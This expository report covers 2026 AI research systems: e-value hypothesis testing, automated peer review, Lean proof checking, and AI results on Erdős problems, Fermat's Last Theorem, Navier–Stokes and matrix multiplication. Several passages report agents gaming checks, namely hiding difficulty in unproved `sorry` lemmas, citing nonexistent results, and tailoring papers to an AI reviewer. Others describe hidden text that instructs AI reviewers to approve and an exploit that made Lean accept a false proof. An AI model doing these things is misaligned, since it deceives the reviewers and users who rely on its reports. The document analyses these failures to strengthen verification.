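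The threshold works because the product also averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false, provided that each new e-value averages at most 1 regardless of the earlier results. If the product reached 20 more than 5% of the time, its average would be above 20 × 0.05 = 1. Similarly, a gambler who starts with one dollar and stakes everything on a series of fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The system can therefore stop testing as soon as the product reaches the threshold. With ordinary p-values, testing repeatedly until one falls below 5% would produce far more false positives.

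Huang and colleagues convert p-values with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If κ is one half, this becomes e = 1/(2√p), and the three e-values above correspond to p-values of about 0.016, 0.39 and 0.005. A p-value of 0.05, which many fields accept as significant, gives an e-value of only 2.2. Reaching 20 in one test would take a p-value of about 0.0006.

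In the ZAP70 example, the first test looked for physical contact between the gene's protein and other proteins involved with interleukin-2. It gave a p-value of 1 and an e-value of 0.5. The second found that ZAP70's activity rose and fell with that of related genes, which raised the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third produced no result. The fourth linked rare variants of the gene to immune traits, with a p-value of 0.00047, and brought the product to 30.78. That is half the product of the completed tests' e-values, so the third test seems to have counted as another 0.5. This is sensible because it removes the advantage of abandoning a test that is going badly.

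To measure the error rate, the researchers scrambled the data so that no real relationships remained. They set the permitted rate at 10%.

| | Published findings in six fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| False hypotheses that passed | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| The same, without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| True hypotheses that passed | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

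The mathematical guarantee holds only if the tests are relevant and the p-values are correct, and both depend on the model. These results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses passed. Misread p-values were the most common cause of the Popper failures that the researchers examined.

The guarantee also assumes that the model learned nothing about the data in training. A model trained on papers that used the same public datasets may be able to predict which tests will succeed. The experiment with scrambled data could not detect this, because scrambling removes the patterns that those papers described.

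A hypothesis that passes a test with a valid 10% false-positive rate can have much less than a 90% chance of being true. Suppose a system tests 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and passes 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Six true hypotheses and nine false ones pass, so most of the apparent discoveries are wrong.

### Attempts that nobody reports

Popper's error rate applies to one hypothesis, with every test counted. If a system runs the procedure on 20 false hypotheses at a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one passes is as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A paper that reported only the hypothesis that passed could describe every test of it accurately and still mislead readers. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the product required for each of the 20 hypotheses to pass would have to rise from 20 to 400.

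Selection within a single investigation does even more damage. If an agent leaves out every e-value below 1, the product can only grow, and any false hypothesis will pass eventually. Choosing among analyses also inflates the product. If an agent analyses each dataset in three independent ways and keeps the smallest p-value, then with κ at one half, the average e-value for a false hypothesis rises from 1 to 1.6. After five such tests, the product averages about 10.5, when it should average at most 1.

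None of this requires an intention to deceive. After a disappointing result, an agent may look for a bug, change the analysis and run it again, but accept a good result without looking for bugs. People do this too, but an agent can try hundreds of versions of an analysis overnight. A log that the agent cannot edit would let others count these attempts, and the public register that Bisht and colleagues propose would let them count hypotheses.

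### What others can repeat

Replication depends on what the original researchers release. In their August 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues examined the papers and public materials for 24 research systems:

| Released or reported | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Instructions given to the models | 17 | 71% |
| How the researchers selected results | 16 | 67% |
| Random seeds or records of runs | 9 | 38% |
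| Any check that the ideas were new | 9 | 38% |

A random seed is a starting number that fixes a program's random choices. Without the seeds or a record of the run, another team can run the code but may get a different result, and can't tell whether chance or a mistake caused the difference. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still runs, so fewer than 83% of the systems may be usable.

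They also warn that some of their labels are uncertain. One person coded all the systems, and a second independently coded ten. The two agreed 90% of the time on what the developers had released, but only 60% on novelty checks and on the selection of results. The second coder read only abstracts, which often omit such details, so the true reliability may be higher. The figures for code and seeds are fairly reliable, but the figure for novelty checks is a rough estimate.

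### The AI Scientist and human reviewers

Peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before publication, is the usual check on a finished study. The developers of The AI Scientist submitted its papers to peer review in 2025, and *Nature* published the results in March 2026 as *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. They gave the system the theme of a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and it produced ideas, experiments and complete papers. People picked the most promising output at each stage without editing it, then submitted three papers. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones.

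One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. The team had decided beforehand to withdraw all three. The successful paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop on ideas that had failed.

The system can therefore write a paper that experts find acceptable, but the standard was modest. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have got in, and people had already selected these three. The main conference accepted 32%, and the developers judged that none of their papers would have met its standard. They also list common faults in the system's papers, including inaccurate citations and wrong implementations of the main idea, which reviewers could easily miss if they don't run the code.

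### Automated review and ScientistTwo

Human reviewers are too slow to judge hundreds of machine-written papers, so The AI Scientist's developers built an Automated Reviewer. It writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision. On 2025 papers, which were too recent to be in its training data, it had a balanced accuracy of 66%, the same as human reviewers in an earlier experiment. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of conference-accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts and the share of conference-rejected papers that it also rejects.

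The Automated Reviewer and the human reviewers have equal averages but make opposite kinds of error. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the human reviewers accepted 17%. If a conference received 100 papers and accepted 32, the Automated Reviewer would, at these rates, accept about 27 of those 32 and 35 of the other 68. More than half of its acceptances would therefore be papers the conference had rejected. It could help remove the weakest papers, but its approval is weak evidence that a paper is good.

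*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, September 2026) describes a larger test, in which an AI system tried to improve on the methods of 107 papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences. *ScientistTwo* reports better results on 86 of the problems, with an average gain of 25.2% and a median of 7.7%. Each attempt took about two and a half days and cost $3,765 on average.

The gains were measured by running code on benchmarks, which is a stronger check than any reviewer's opinion. They may still be somewhat overstated, because the system chose its best idea by comparing scores on the same benchmarks it then reported.

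ScientistTwo improves its papers using an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer, running extra experiments to answer its criticisms. ScientistTwo did not use the Stanford Agentic Reviewer when writing the papers. The table shows the share of 49 papers that each reviewer accepted.

| Rounds of review | ScholarPeer | Stanford Agentic Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| One | 79.6% | 73.5% |
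| Two | 93.9% | 69.4% |

Both reviewers rated the papers much higher after the first round, so the extra experiments probably improved them. After the second round, ScholarPeer accepted seven more papers and the Stanford reviewer accepted two fewer. The drop of two papers could be chance, but we would expect this pattern if the system had begun to tailor its papers to ScholarPeer. A reviewer whose feedback helps shape a paper is therefore a poor judge of the final version.

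Nam and colleagues also report that their system's papers scored higher on average than the accepted papers from two of the three conferences. Those averages leave out the 21 problems on which the system failed. If the failures count as rejections, the Stanford reviewer accepted 62 of 107 attempts, compared with 94 of the 107 human papers that supplied the problems. The human papers had an advantage because they had already passed peer review. Nine researchers also compared 33 of the system's papers with the human ones and rated the system's papers equal overall, slightly weaker in method and stronger in experiments.

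An audit of the code found problems that are hard to see in a manuscript. Before the system made corrections, 11 of 50 papers described a method that did not match the code, and one solution broke the rules of its task. The researchers added agents to look for these faults, and the final 49 papers passed every part of the audit. But the agents looked for the same kinds of fault that the audit measured, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the papers are free of other kinds.

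A favourable automated review shows that a paper resembles those that reviewers accept, but not that the code does what the paper describes, that the idea is new or that the conclusion is true. Ding and colleagues add that a manuscript can contain hidden text instructing an AI reviewer to approve it.

Giving the reviewer the evidence without the author's reasoning may help. In *AutoResearch* (2026), the agent that judges a result receives the hypothesis, the plan and the experimental files, but not the chain of thought that produced them. In a comparison limited to one project, on matching images with text, the system's own developers found five problems in its work and between 11 and 27 in the work of other research systems.

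### Systems that learn from their own scores

A weak check does more harm when it also determines what the system tries next. Ding and colleagues looked for closed loops, in which each result shapes the next step. They counted a loop as externally validated only if something outside the system, such as a physical measurement or an independent checker, determined how the hypothesis changed.

Nine of the 24 systems had closed loops. Seven of them, including The AI Scientist, relied on a benchmark score, another internal measure or an automated reviewer. An eighth system's developers claimed a closed loop but released no evidence of how it worked. Only CAMEO, a materials system from 2020, met the standard, because each physical measurement helped to select the next experiment. CAMEO did not use a language model. ChatBattery, which designs battery materials, came close, but the laboratory tested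 only its final candidate.

The standard is strict for machine learning, where a higher benchmark score is sometimes the whole aim of the research. The count is also uncertain, because the two coders agreed on a system's level of autonomy only half the time. The survey concentrates on machine-learning research, so it leaves out Robin, whose second round of drugs drew on laboratory results from the first.

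## How computers check proofs

In mathematics, a proof checker can give a research loop the outside check that most of those systems lacked, by checking whether each proof is valid. The main checker in recent AI work is Lean, a programming language in which people and models write both theorems and programs.

### Statements as types

Programming languages sort values into types, such as numbers and text, and do not run a program that tries to divide text by a number. Lean extends this to mathematics. *Notes on Lean* explains that a mathematical statement is a type. Proving the statement means constructing an expression of that type, called a term. A false statement such as 1 = 0 is a type with no terms, so it has no proof.

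Here is a theorem with a one-line proof:

```
theorem wet_street (Rain Wet : Prop) (h : Rain → Wet) (r : Rain) : Wet :=
  h r
```

The first line contains the statement. `Rain` and `Wet` can be any two propositions, `h` is a proof that the first implies the second, and `r` is a proof of the first. The claim to prove, `Wet`, comes after the last colon. The second line is the proof. In Lean, a proof of "Rain implies Wet" is a function that turns any proof of `Rain` into a proof of `Wet`, so `h r` applies that function to `r`. Lean checks the proof by comparing types. `h` takes an input of type `Rain`, `r` has that type, and the output has type `Wet`, as claimed. If the second line were just `r`, Lean would reject it and report that it expected a proof of `Wet` but found a proof of `Rain`.

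For longer proofs, people and models mostly write tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "split into cases" that build the term. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* (2026) proves one small theorem both by writing the term directly and by using tactics, and gets the same term. A small program called the kernel then checks the term. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a faulty tactic may build a bad term but can't get it accepted. Users therefore have to trust the kernel but not the much larger software around it. The kernel is also small enough for other programmers to write independent versions and check the same proof with them.

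Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing proof. An author can use it to outline an argument, confirm that the steps fit together, and fill the gaps later.

### Propose, check and revise

The simplest proof-writing agent in Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, works in a loop:

1. The agent receives a Lean file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
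2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, thinks about the problem and edits the part of the file it may change.
3. Lean compiles the file and returns any error message to the model, which edits again.
4. If gaps remain when the session ends, the model writes what it has learned as comments in the file, and a new session starts from there.
5. Once no `sorry` is left, a separate program confirms that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof adds no forbidden assumptions.

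Many copies of the model can run independently, and the others stop when one succeeds. An error message helps more than a simple rejection because it shows which line failed and what Lean required there. A model that writes a proof in ordinary prose gets no such feedback unless an expert reads it.

Checking a proof also takes much less time than writing one. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service in which an open-weight model writes Lean proofs. The model's writing takes 86% of the running time and Lean's checks take 9%. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, the service costs $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts.

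The same verdicts can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1's training needed questions with known answers and could reward a right answer that came from bad reasoning. Training with Lean needs only a statement of the problem, and Lean checks the reasoning itself, so a model can practise on problems that nobody has solved. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, and it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). When every attempt at a problem fails, AlphaProof can generate variants of it and train on those, since some may be easy enough to solve.

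### The Erdős and OEIS study

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions. A website run by Thomas Bloom lists more than 1,200 problems by Erdős and his collaborators. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their most elaborate agent on all 353 problem statements that volunteers had written in Lean by February 2026. The agent solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem.

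They also ran it on 492 conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Gemini had picked these as good candidates for automatic proof and translated them into Lean. The agent proved 44, and a manual review found that all 44 were correctly translated and previously unproved.

One of the nine, problem 125, had been open since 1996. It concerns the sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums always make up at least some fixed share, above zero, of the whole numbers up to any cutoff. The agent proved that they don't, because for some cutoffs the share is as close to zero as one likes.

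The count of nine somewhat overstates the result. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) notes that the nine statements come from seven problems. The agent clearly resolved four of these, and a fifth depended on the meaning of one word. The last two remain open, because the agent settled only two of three parts of one and a variant of the other. Bloom also notes that many Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only routine changes to known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems for their difficulty and interest. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them with a budget of $300 each, and four other models solved none.

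The cost per problem covers only successful searches. If each of the 353 searches had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or $11,800 for each of the nine solutions. The true figure may be higher, because unsuccessful searches could last up to 3,000 sessions.

### A simple agent against an elaborate one

The elaborate agent extends the basic loop: it can also use AlphaProof to fill a gap in an outline, and its copies share a pool of unfinished proofs. Another model compares these proofs to give them Elo ratings, as in Co-Scientist, and the agent mostly develops the highest-rated ones.

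Afterwards, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic agent on the same nine problems, and it solved them all. They compared costs in detail on six. The elaborate agent cost between a fifth and half as much as the basic agent on two hard problems, including 125, and about twice as much on the other four. The test favoured the elaborate agent because it included only problems which that agent had already solved, leaving out any that only the basic agent could solve.

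The choice of model mattered more. The basic agent solved none of the nine with either of two smaller Gemini models, and AlphaProof by itself also solved none. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) then gave simple agents the same 492 OEIS conjectures and allowed $50 for each. Claude Opus 4.8 proved or disproved 147, more than three times the original 44, at an average of about $10 per success, which is similar to the original agent's cost. The models were two to three months newer, which probably explains much of the gain. But on a sample of 100 conjectures, neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor the addition of subagents and a memory made a difference to the success rate. The conjectures may not be very important, since for nearly half of them the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no references.

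In many failed runs on Erdős problems, the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one helper statement, which said nearly the same thing as the theorem and was left unproved with `sorry`. In others, it described a missing step as an established result from the literature, but no such result existed. A reader might miss either fault in a ten-page prose proof, but in Lean the `sorry` stays in the file and the proof does not count.

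### Autoformalization

Autoformalization is the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. Translating a statement takes few lines but requires care about what its author meant. Translating a proof takes far more lines, because papers skip steps that readers can supply and rely on earlier results that may not have been formalized in Lean. Mathlib, the main shared Lean library, covers only part of mathematics.

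In *LeanMarathon* (2026), agents formalized all seven main theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems in about 27,000 lines of code. Both papers contained proofs found with AI help, which makes an independent check especially useful. A system called Gauss had earlier produced about 200,000 lines to verify prize-winning proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. In the 8-dimensional case, it started from a detailed plan that people had written.

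### Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest formalization so far is of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long and drew on a large body of earlier work. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began leading a project to formalize a proof, with funding for five years.

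In August 2026, dozens of agents running an unreleased Claude model completed a formal proof in 11 days. According to Anthropic, the proof contains about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and 29,500 intermediate theorems. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally suggested what to do next, but wrote none of the proof. The agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument and built on Mathlib and files from earlier human projects.

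The agents wrote about six billion tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window 6,000 times, so they needed a shared record outside any one model. In the first attempts, they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The attempt that succeeded used Prove2Me, a platform developed with researchers from Columbia University's DAPLab (2026). It keeps every statement in one graph and links each one to the statements its proof depends on. An agent could look up which theorems were still unproved, prove one, and leave it for others to use, without reading the other proofs.

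Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, describes how agents reviewed each other's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. These reviews saved effort, but the result would have been correct without them, because Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof of the false lemma.

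Prove2Me checked each proof separately and assumed the statements that proof relied on were true. Two theorems that relied on each other could therefore both have passed without either having a real proof. To rule this out, the team rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as a single project after the platform marked the theorem as proved. The team also ran the proof through Lean's kernel again and through nanoda, an independent version of the kernel written in another programming language, and both accepted it.

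Buzzard also checked the proof, and it passed, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog. The post says the proof reveals essentially nothing mathematically, since number theorists were already confident in Wiles's theorem. Buzzard is interested in what the method could do next. If agents can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, they could check new papers as they appear and find gaps in old ones.

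### When the formal statement means something else

The kernel checks that a proof matches a statement. It can't check that the statement says what its author meant. Lean accepts this theorem, for example:

```
theorem surprise (n : ℕ) : n - (n + 1) = 0 := by omega
```

Here ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `omega` is a tactic for whole-number arithmetic. With *n* = 5, the theorem becomes 5 − 6 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic the answer is −1, but subtraction on ℕ has to return a natural number, so Lean defines the result as 0 whenever it would be negative. The theorem would be false for integers, and Lean would reject every attempt to prove it.

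The convention can make the formal version of a serious claim trivially true. Suppose someone conjectures that a sequence of natural numbers *a*(*n*) never rises, and writes this in Lean as *a*(*n*) − *a*(*n* + 1) ≥ 0. The formula would be correct with ordinary subtraction, but subtraction on ℕ never gives a negative result, so the formula holds for every sequence, including rising ones such as 1, 2, 3, 4. An agent could give a valid one-line proof of it. Writing *a*(*n* + 1) ≤ *a*(*n*) avoids the problem.

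Ambiguous words cause the same problem even without any quirk of Lean. Erdős problem 741 asks about the "density" of certain sets, meaning roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. For some sets, this share never approaches a single value. The share of numbers that begin with the digit 1 keeps swinging between 1/9 and 5/9 as one counts higher, so this set has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9, but no density in the strict sense. For the first part of the problem, the agent disproved the claim about strict density and proved the claim about upper density. The claim about lower density is still open. Both proofs were valid and passed Lean's check, but only mathematicians could decide which question Erdős had meant.

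In another case, the agent solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, but only for real-valued functions. Green then explained that the question was meant to be about complex-valued functions. The researchers found a likely counterexample to that version by numerical search, and the agent proved that it was a counterexample.

Several precautions reduce the risk. For the OEIS conjectures, the agent first had to prove that the formal definition of each sequence gave the right opening terms. This would catch a sequence that started one place too late, but not the faulty subtraction above, where the mistake is in the claim about the sequence. Experts also compared the formal version of each solved problem with the original. Adamczewski did not review the 147 later successes this way, and expects some of the 492 translations to be wrong. Since a wrong translation is often easier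 to prove or disprove, the success rate of 30% may be somewhat too high.

The Fermat proof is much safer in this respect. Its final statement uses only addition, powers and positive whole numbers, and the team showed that it implies Mathlib's own version of the theorem. The thousands of definitions inside the proof can't weaken that statement, because they don't appear in it. They do affect the proof's other results. Its theorems with famous names, such as Ribet's, are restricted to what Fermat's theorem needed, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general results.

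### Axioms and attempts to fool the checker

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, but users can add more, and an axiom that contradicts the others makes every statement provable. In an unfinished proof, `sorry` adds an axiom that stands in for the missing part.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that Lean gave two conflicting answers when asked for a short piece of text starting far past the end of the text. By Lean's logical definition the answer was empty, but the compiled program returned the entire text. Lean's `native_decide` tactic relies on compiled programs, so the security company could use it to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. From that contradiction it derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean displayed the proof as correct.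 The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms revealed an extra one that `native_decide` had added. The developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

Lean's guidance on validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from attempts that may be trying to mislead. It is sensible to treat AI agents' proofs as the second kind, because training rewards agents for getting proofs accepted, and reward hacking is a known risk. Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator, a tool from the organization that develops Lean. It compiles the agent's file in isolation and checks that the theorem statement and every definition it depends on are identical to those in a trusted copy. It also allows only the three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. The user still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation. Adding a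 second kernel, such as nanoda, reduces the risk that a kernel bug lets a false proof through, since the proof would have to pass both kernels.

A rejection is weaker evidence than an acceptance. When Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's results with Comparator, two proofs passed that the earlier checker had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory. Five earlier successes no longer counted because of a defect in the formal statements, so the total fell from 147 to 144. Every attempt at Erdős problem 125 by the system in *h1* (2026) ran into Lean's time limits, which does not show that its ideas were wrong.

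### Proofs that nobody has read

A proof usually explains why a theorem is true, and other mathematicians reuse its ideas. According to Physics World, the mathematician David Bessis argues that relying on Lean may reduce this benefit, because people can't always follow the proofs it accepts.

The Fermat proof supports Bessis's concern. The files Anthropic published have no comments, and about two in five of their theorem statements repeat one from another file word for word. The proof is also hard to maintain, since upgrading to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib required changes to 26% of the proof files. Buzzard's project is therefore continuing, with the aim of adding reusable definitions to Mathlib and producing a guide that lets people explore a modern proof.

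Tsoukalas and colleagues made several of their formal proofs readable by translating them back into ordinary mathematics. One concerns Erdős problem 12, from 1970, which asks in part how dense an infinite set can be if no number in it divides the sum of two larger ones. The agent built its set from blocks of numbers, with large gaps between the blocks. Within a block, the numbers are so close together that the sum of any two is more than twice but less than three times any number in the block smaller than both, so it can't be a multiple of that number. If the numbers come from different blocks, a condition on their remainders rules out divisibility.

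The agent's proof also arranges each block so that no number is the average of two others. The argument above does not need this, because two numbers larger than *a* add up to more than 2*a*. Lean accepts proofs with unnecessary steps, so its approval did not show whether a simpler proof existed. After the solution became public, readers noticed that a small change to the construction in the original 1970 paper would also have answered the question.

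## What AI has proved, and how much people directed it

Most of the Erdős problems that AI agents solved early in 2026 were obscure. By December, AI systems had settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and proof checkers had confirmed the main proofs. Human direction ranged from a single prompt to months of expert guidance.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

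OpenAI's staff chose the problem. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they heard a rumour on September 1 that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier questions. For the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups of agents were asked to prove that flows stay smooth, and others to prove that they can break down. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

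Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on one of the easier questions, about the Euler equations, a version of Navier–Stokes without viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). They showed that flows governed by these equations can break down. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The staff also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to other groups. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received these ideas found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean.

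The agents' solution is a spinning vortex that narrows, lengthens and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid throughout, which the official problem allows, so the proof settles the problem. But Awan (2026) notes in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that the proof does not settle whether a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth.

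Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would amount to about 100 years of continuous work, though they probably did not all run from the start. The software developer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. They wrote 130 billion of those tokens on Navier–Stokes, which would cost about $6.5 million. The agents found the proof themselves, but people decided which problem to spend that money on and which ideas to share. Without a comparison run, nobody can tell how much those decisions helped.

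### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's system drew heavily on an unusual strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed for the problem. The system's human competitors, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, also drew heavily on it. With help from Claude, Codex and other models, they proved that Euler flows can break down under a smooth outside force. They announced their proof 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own result, and the rumour OpenAI had heard turned out to be about their work.

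According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. He had also put drafts into Codex, and he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the model had solved its Euler problem, which had no outside force, with an entirely different method. However, the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

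OpenAI at first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. After an investigation, it said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, even through training. Buckmaster had said all along that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI copied the work, although outsiders can't inspect the training data to confirm its account. The similar methods are weak evidence of copying, since both teams started from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's ideas. The rumour clearly mattered, because it suggested that such problems were within reach. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that a mere rumour can now set off a huge AI effort before the original project has matured, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising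 ideas secret. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the related question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's earlier one, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

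### Hundreds of results from single prompts

On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results from an unreleased model, each solving an open problem or making substantial progress on one. Almost all came from one agent given one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). People contribute to such results mainly before the run, by choosing and wording the problem. The collection includes a solution to the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction.

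Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third of the results came with formal proofs and roughly 250 did not. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of those 250 in October after someone found a sign error. That is about 1%, but the true error rate is probably higher because mathematicians will need months to finish checking the rest.

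### A new way to multiply matrices

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81, and decades of further work lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October, OpenAI released a proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and in November it released a proof that no lower exponent is achievable.

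Strassen cut each matrix into four blocks and found how to multiply the matrices with seven block products instead of eight. Repeating this method within each block product gives an exponent of log 7 / log 2, or about 2.81. In general, if *r* block products are enough for matrices cut into *v* rows and *v* columns of blocks, the exponent is log *r* / log *v*.

OpenAI's improvement starts from polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 5*z* + 2*z*². Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, isolates the idea and extends it. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial *A*, with *a* coefficients, by many others, *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, with *b* coefficients each:

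1. For each *j* from 1 to *c*, form *E*ⱼ = *P*ⱼ − *zP*ⱼ₊₁ and multiply it by *A*. This takes *c* multiplications and involves *c* + 1 of the polynomials.
2. Multiply the *j*-th result by *z*^(*j* − 1) and add them all up. Everything cancels except the first product, *AP*₁, and the last one, which *z*^*c* shifts to much higher powers of *z*.
3. Read off *AP*₁. The first result from step 1 was *AP*₁ − *zAP*₂, so subtraction gives *AP*₂, then *AP*₃, and so on.

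This produces *c* + 1 products from *c* multiplications, but each *E*ⱼ has one more coefficient than *P*ⱼ, which cancels the saving. OpenAI's construction gains something extra from the gap that step 2 leaves between the two products. If *c* is at least *a* + 2*b* − 1, the gap has room for at least *b* coefficients.

To fill it, take another polynomial *Q* and add one of its coefficients, multiplied by a symbol ε, to each *E*ⱼ. The coefficient goes in a position that *E*ⱼ already uses, so *E*ⱼ doesn't get longer. The sum in step 2 now also contains ε*AQ*, shifted so that *b* of its coefficients land in the gap, and dividing by ε recovers them. The other coefficients of *AQ* overlap with the products we want, but they have a factor of ε, so they disappear when we set ε to zero.

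If *a* and *b* are both 10 and *c* is 30, 30 multiplications give 31 complete products and the middle part of another. The number of outputs rises by a fraction 2/*c*, or 6.7%, while the polynomials get longer by a fraction 3/*c*, or 10%.

Pass turns this into a method for matrices by using polynomials in 2*d* variables and applying the trick in each one, so that the gains multiply. One round applies this twice. It shrinks each side of the matrices by a factor of about (1 + 2/*c*)^(4*d*) and makes the polynomials longer by a factor of about 1 + 3/(*c* − 1). After many rounds, the work that remains is about *L*^(6*d*) small matrix products, where *L* is the final length of the polynomials. Dividing the logarithms, as in Strassen's case, gives an exponent of

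(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*).

With *c* = 2 the exponent is 3, the same as for the ordinary method. With *c* = 10 it is 2.367, below the old record, and with *c* = 100 it is 2.261. As *c* grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. The method has no practical use because it is faster than ordinary methods only on extremely large matrices.

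OpenAI's proof showed that such algorithms exist but did not construct one. People understood the result quickly, although a machine had found it. Pass published an explicit algorithm within a month, and two other groups extended the result to other number systems.

The November proof works by contradiction. A method faster than *n*^2.25 could repeatedly compress networks that check whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than a proven minimum. Maier notes that the Lean version covers algorithms that add, subtract and multiply but not ones that divide, an omission that makes little difference to the exponent. On December 5, Go Check Yourself reported an independent rebuild of the Lean proof in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), and two separate kernels accepted it.

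### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Formally, it describes where a function called the zeta function equals zero. It implies a limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 38 billion primes up to a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

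Alpöge announced a proof on November 20. He had chosen the problem and been working with Claude for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement that he saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16.

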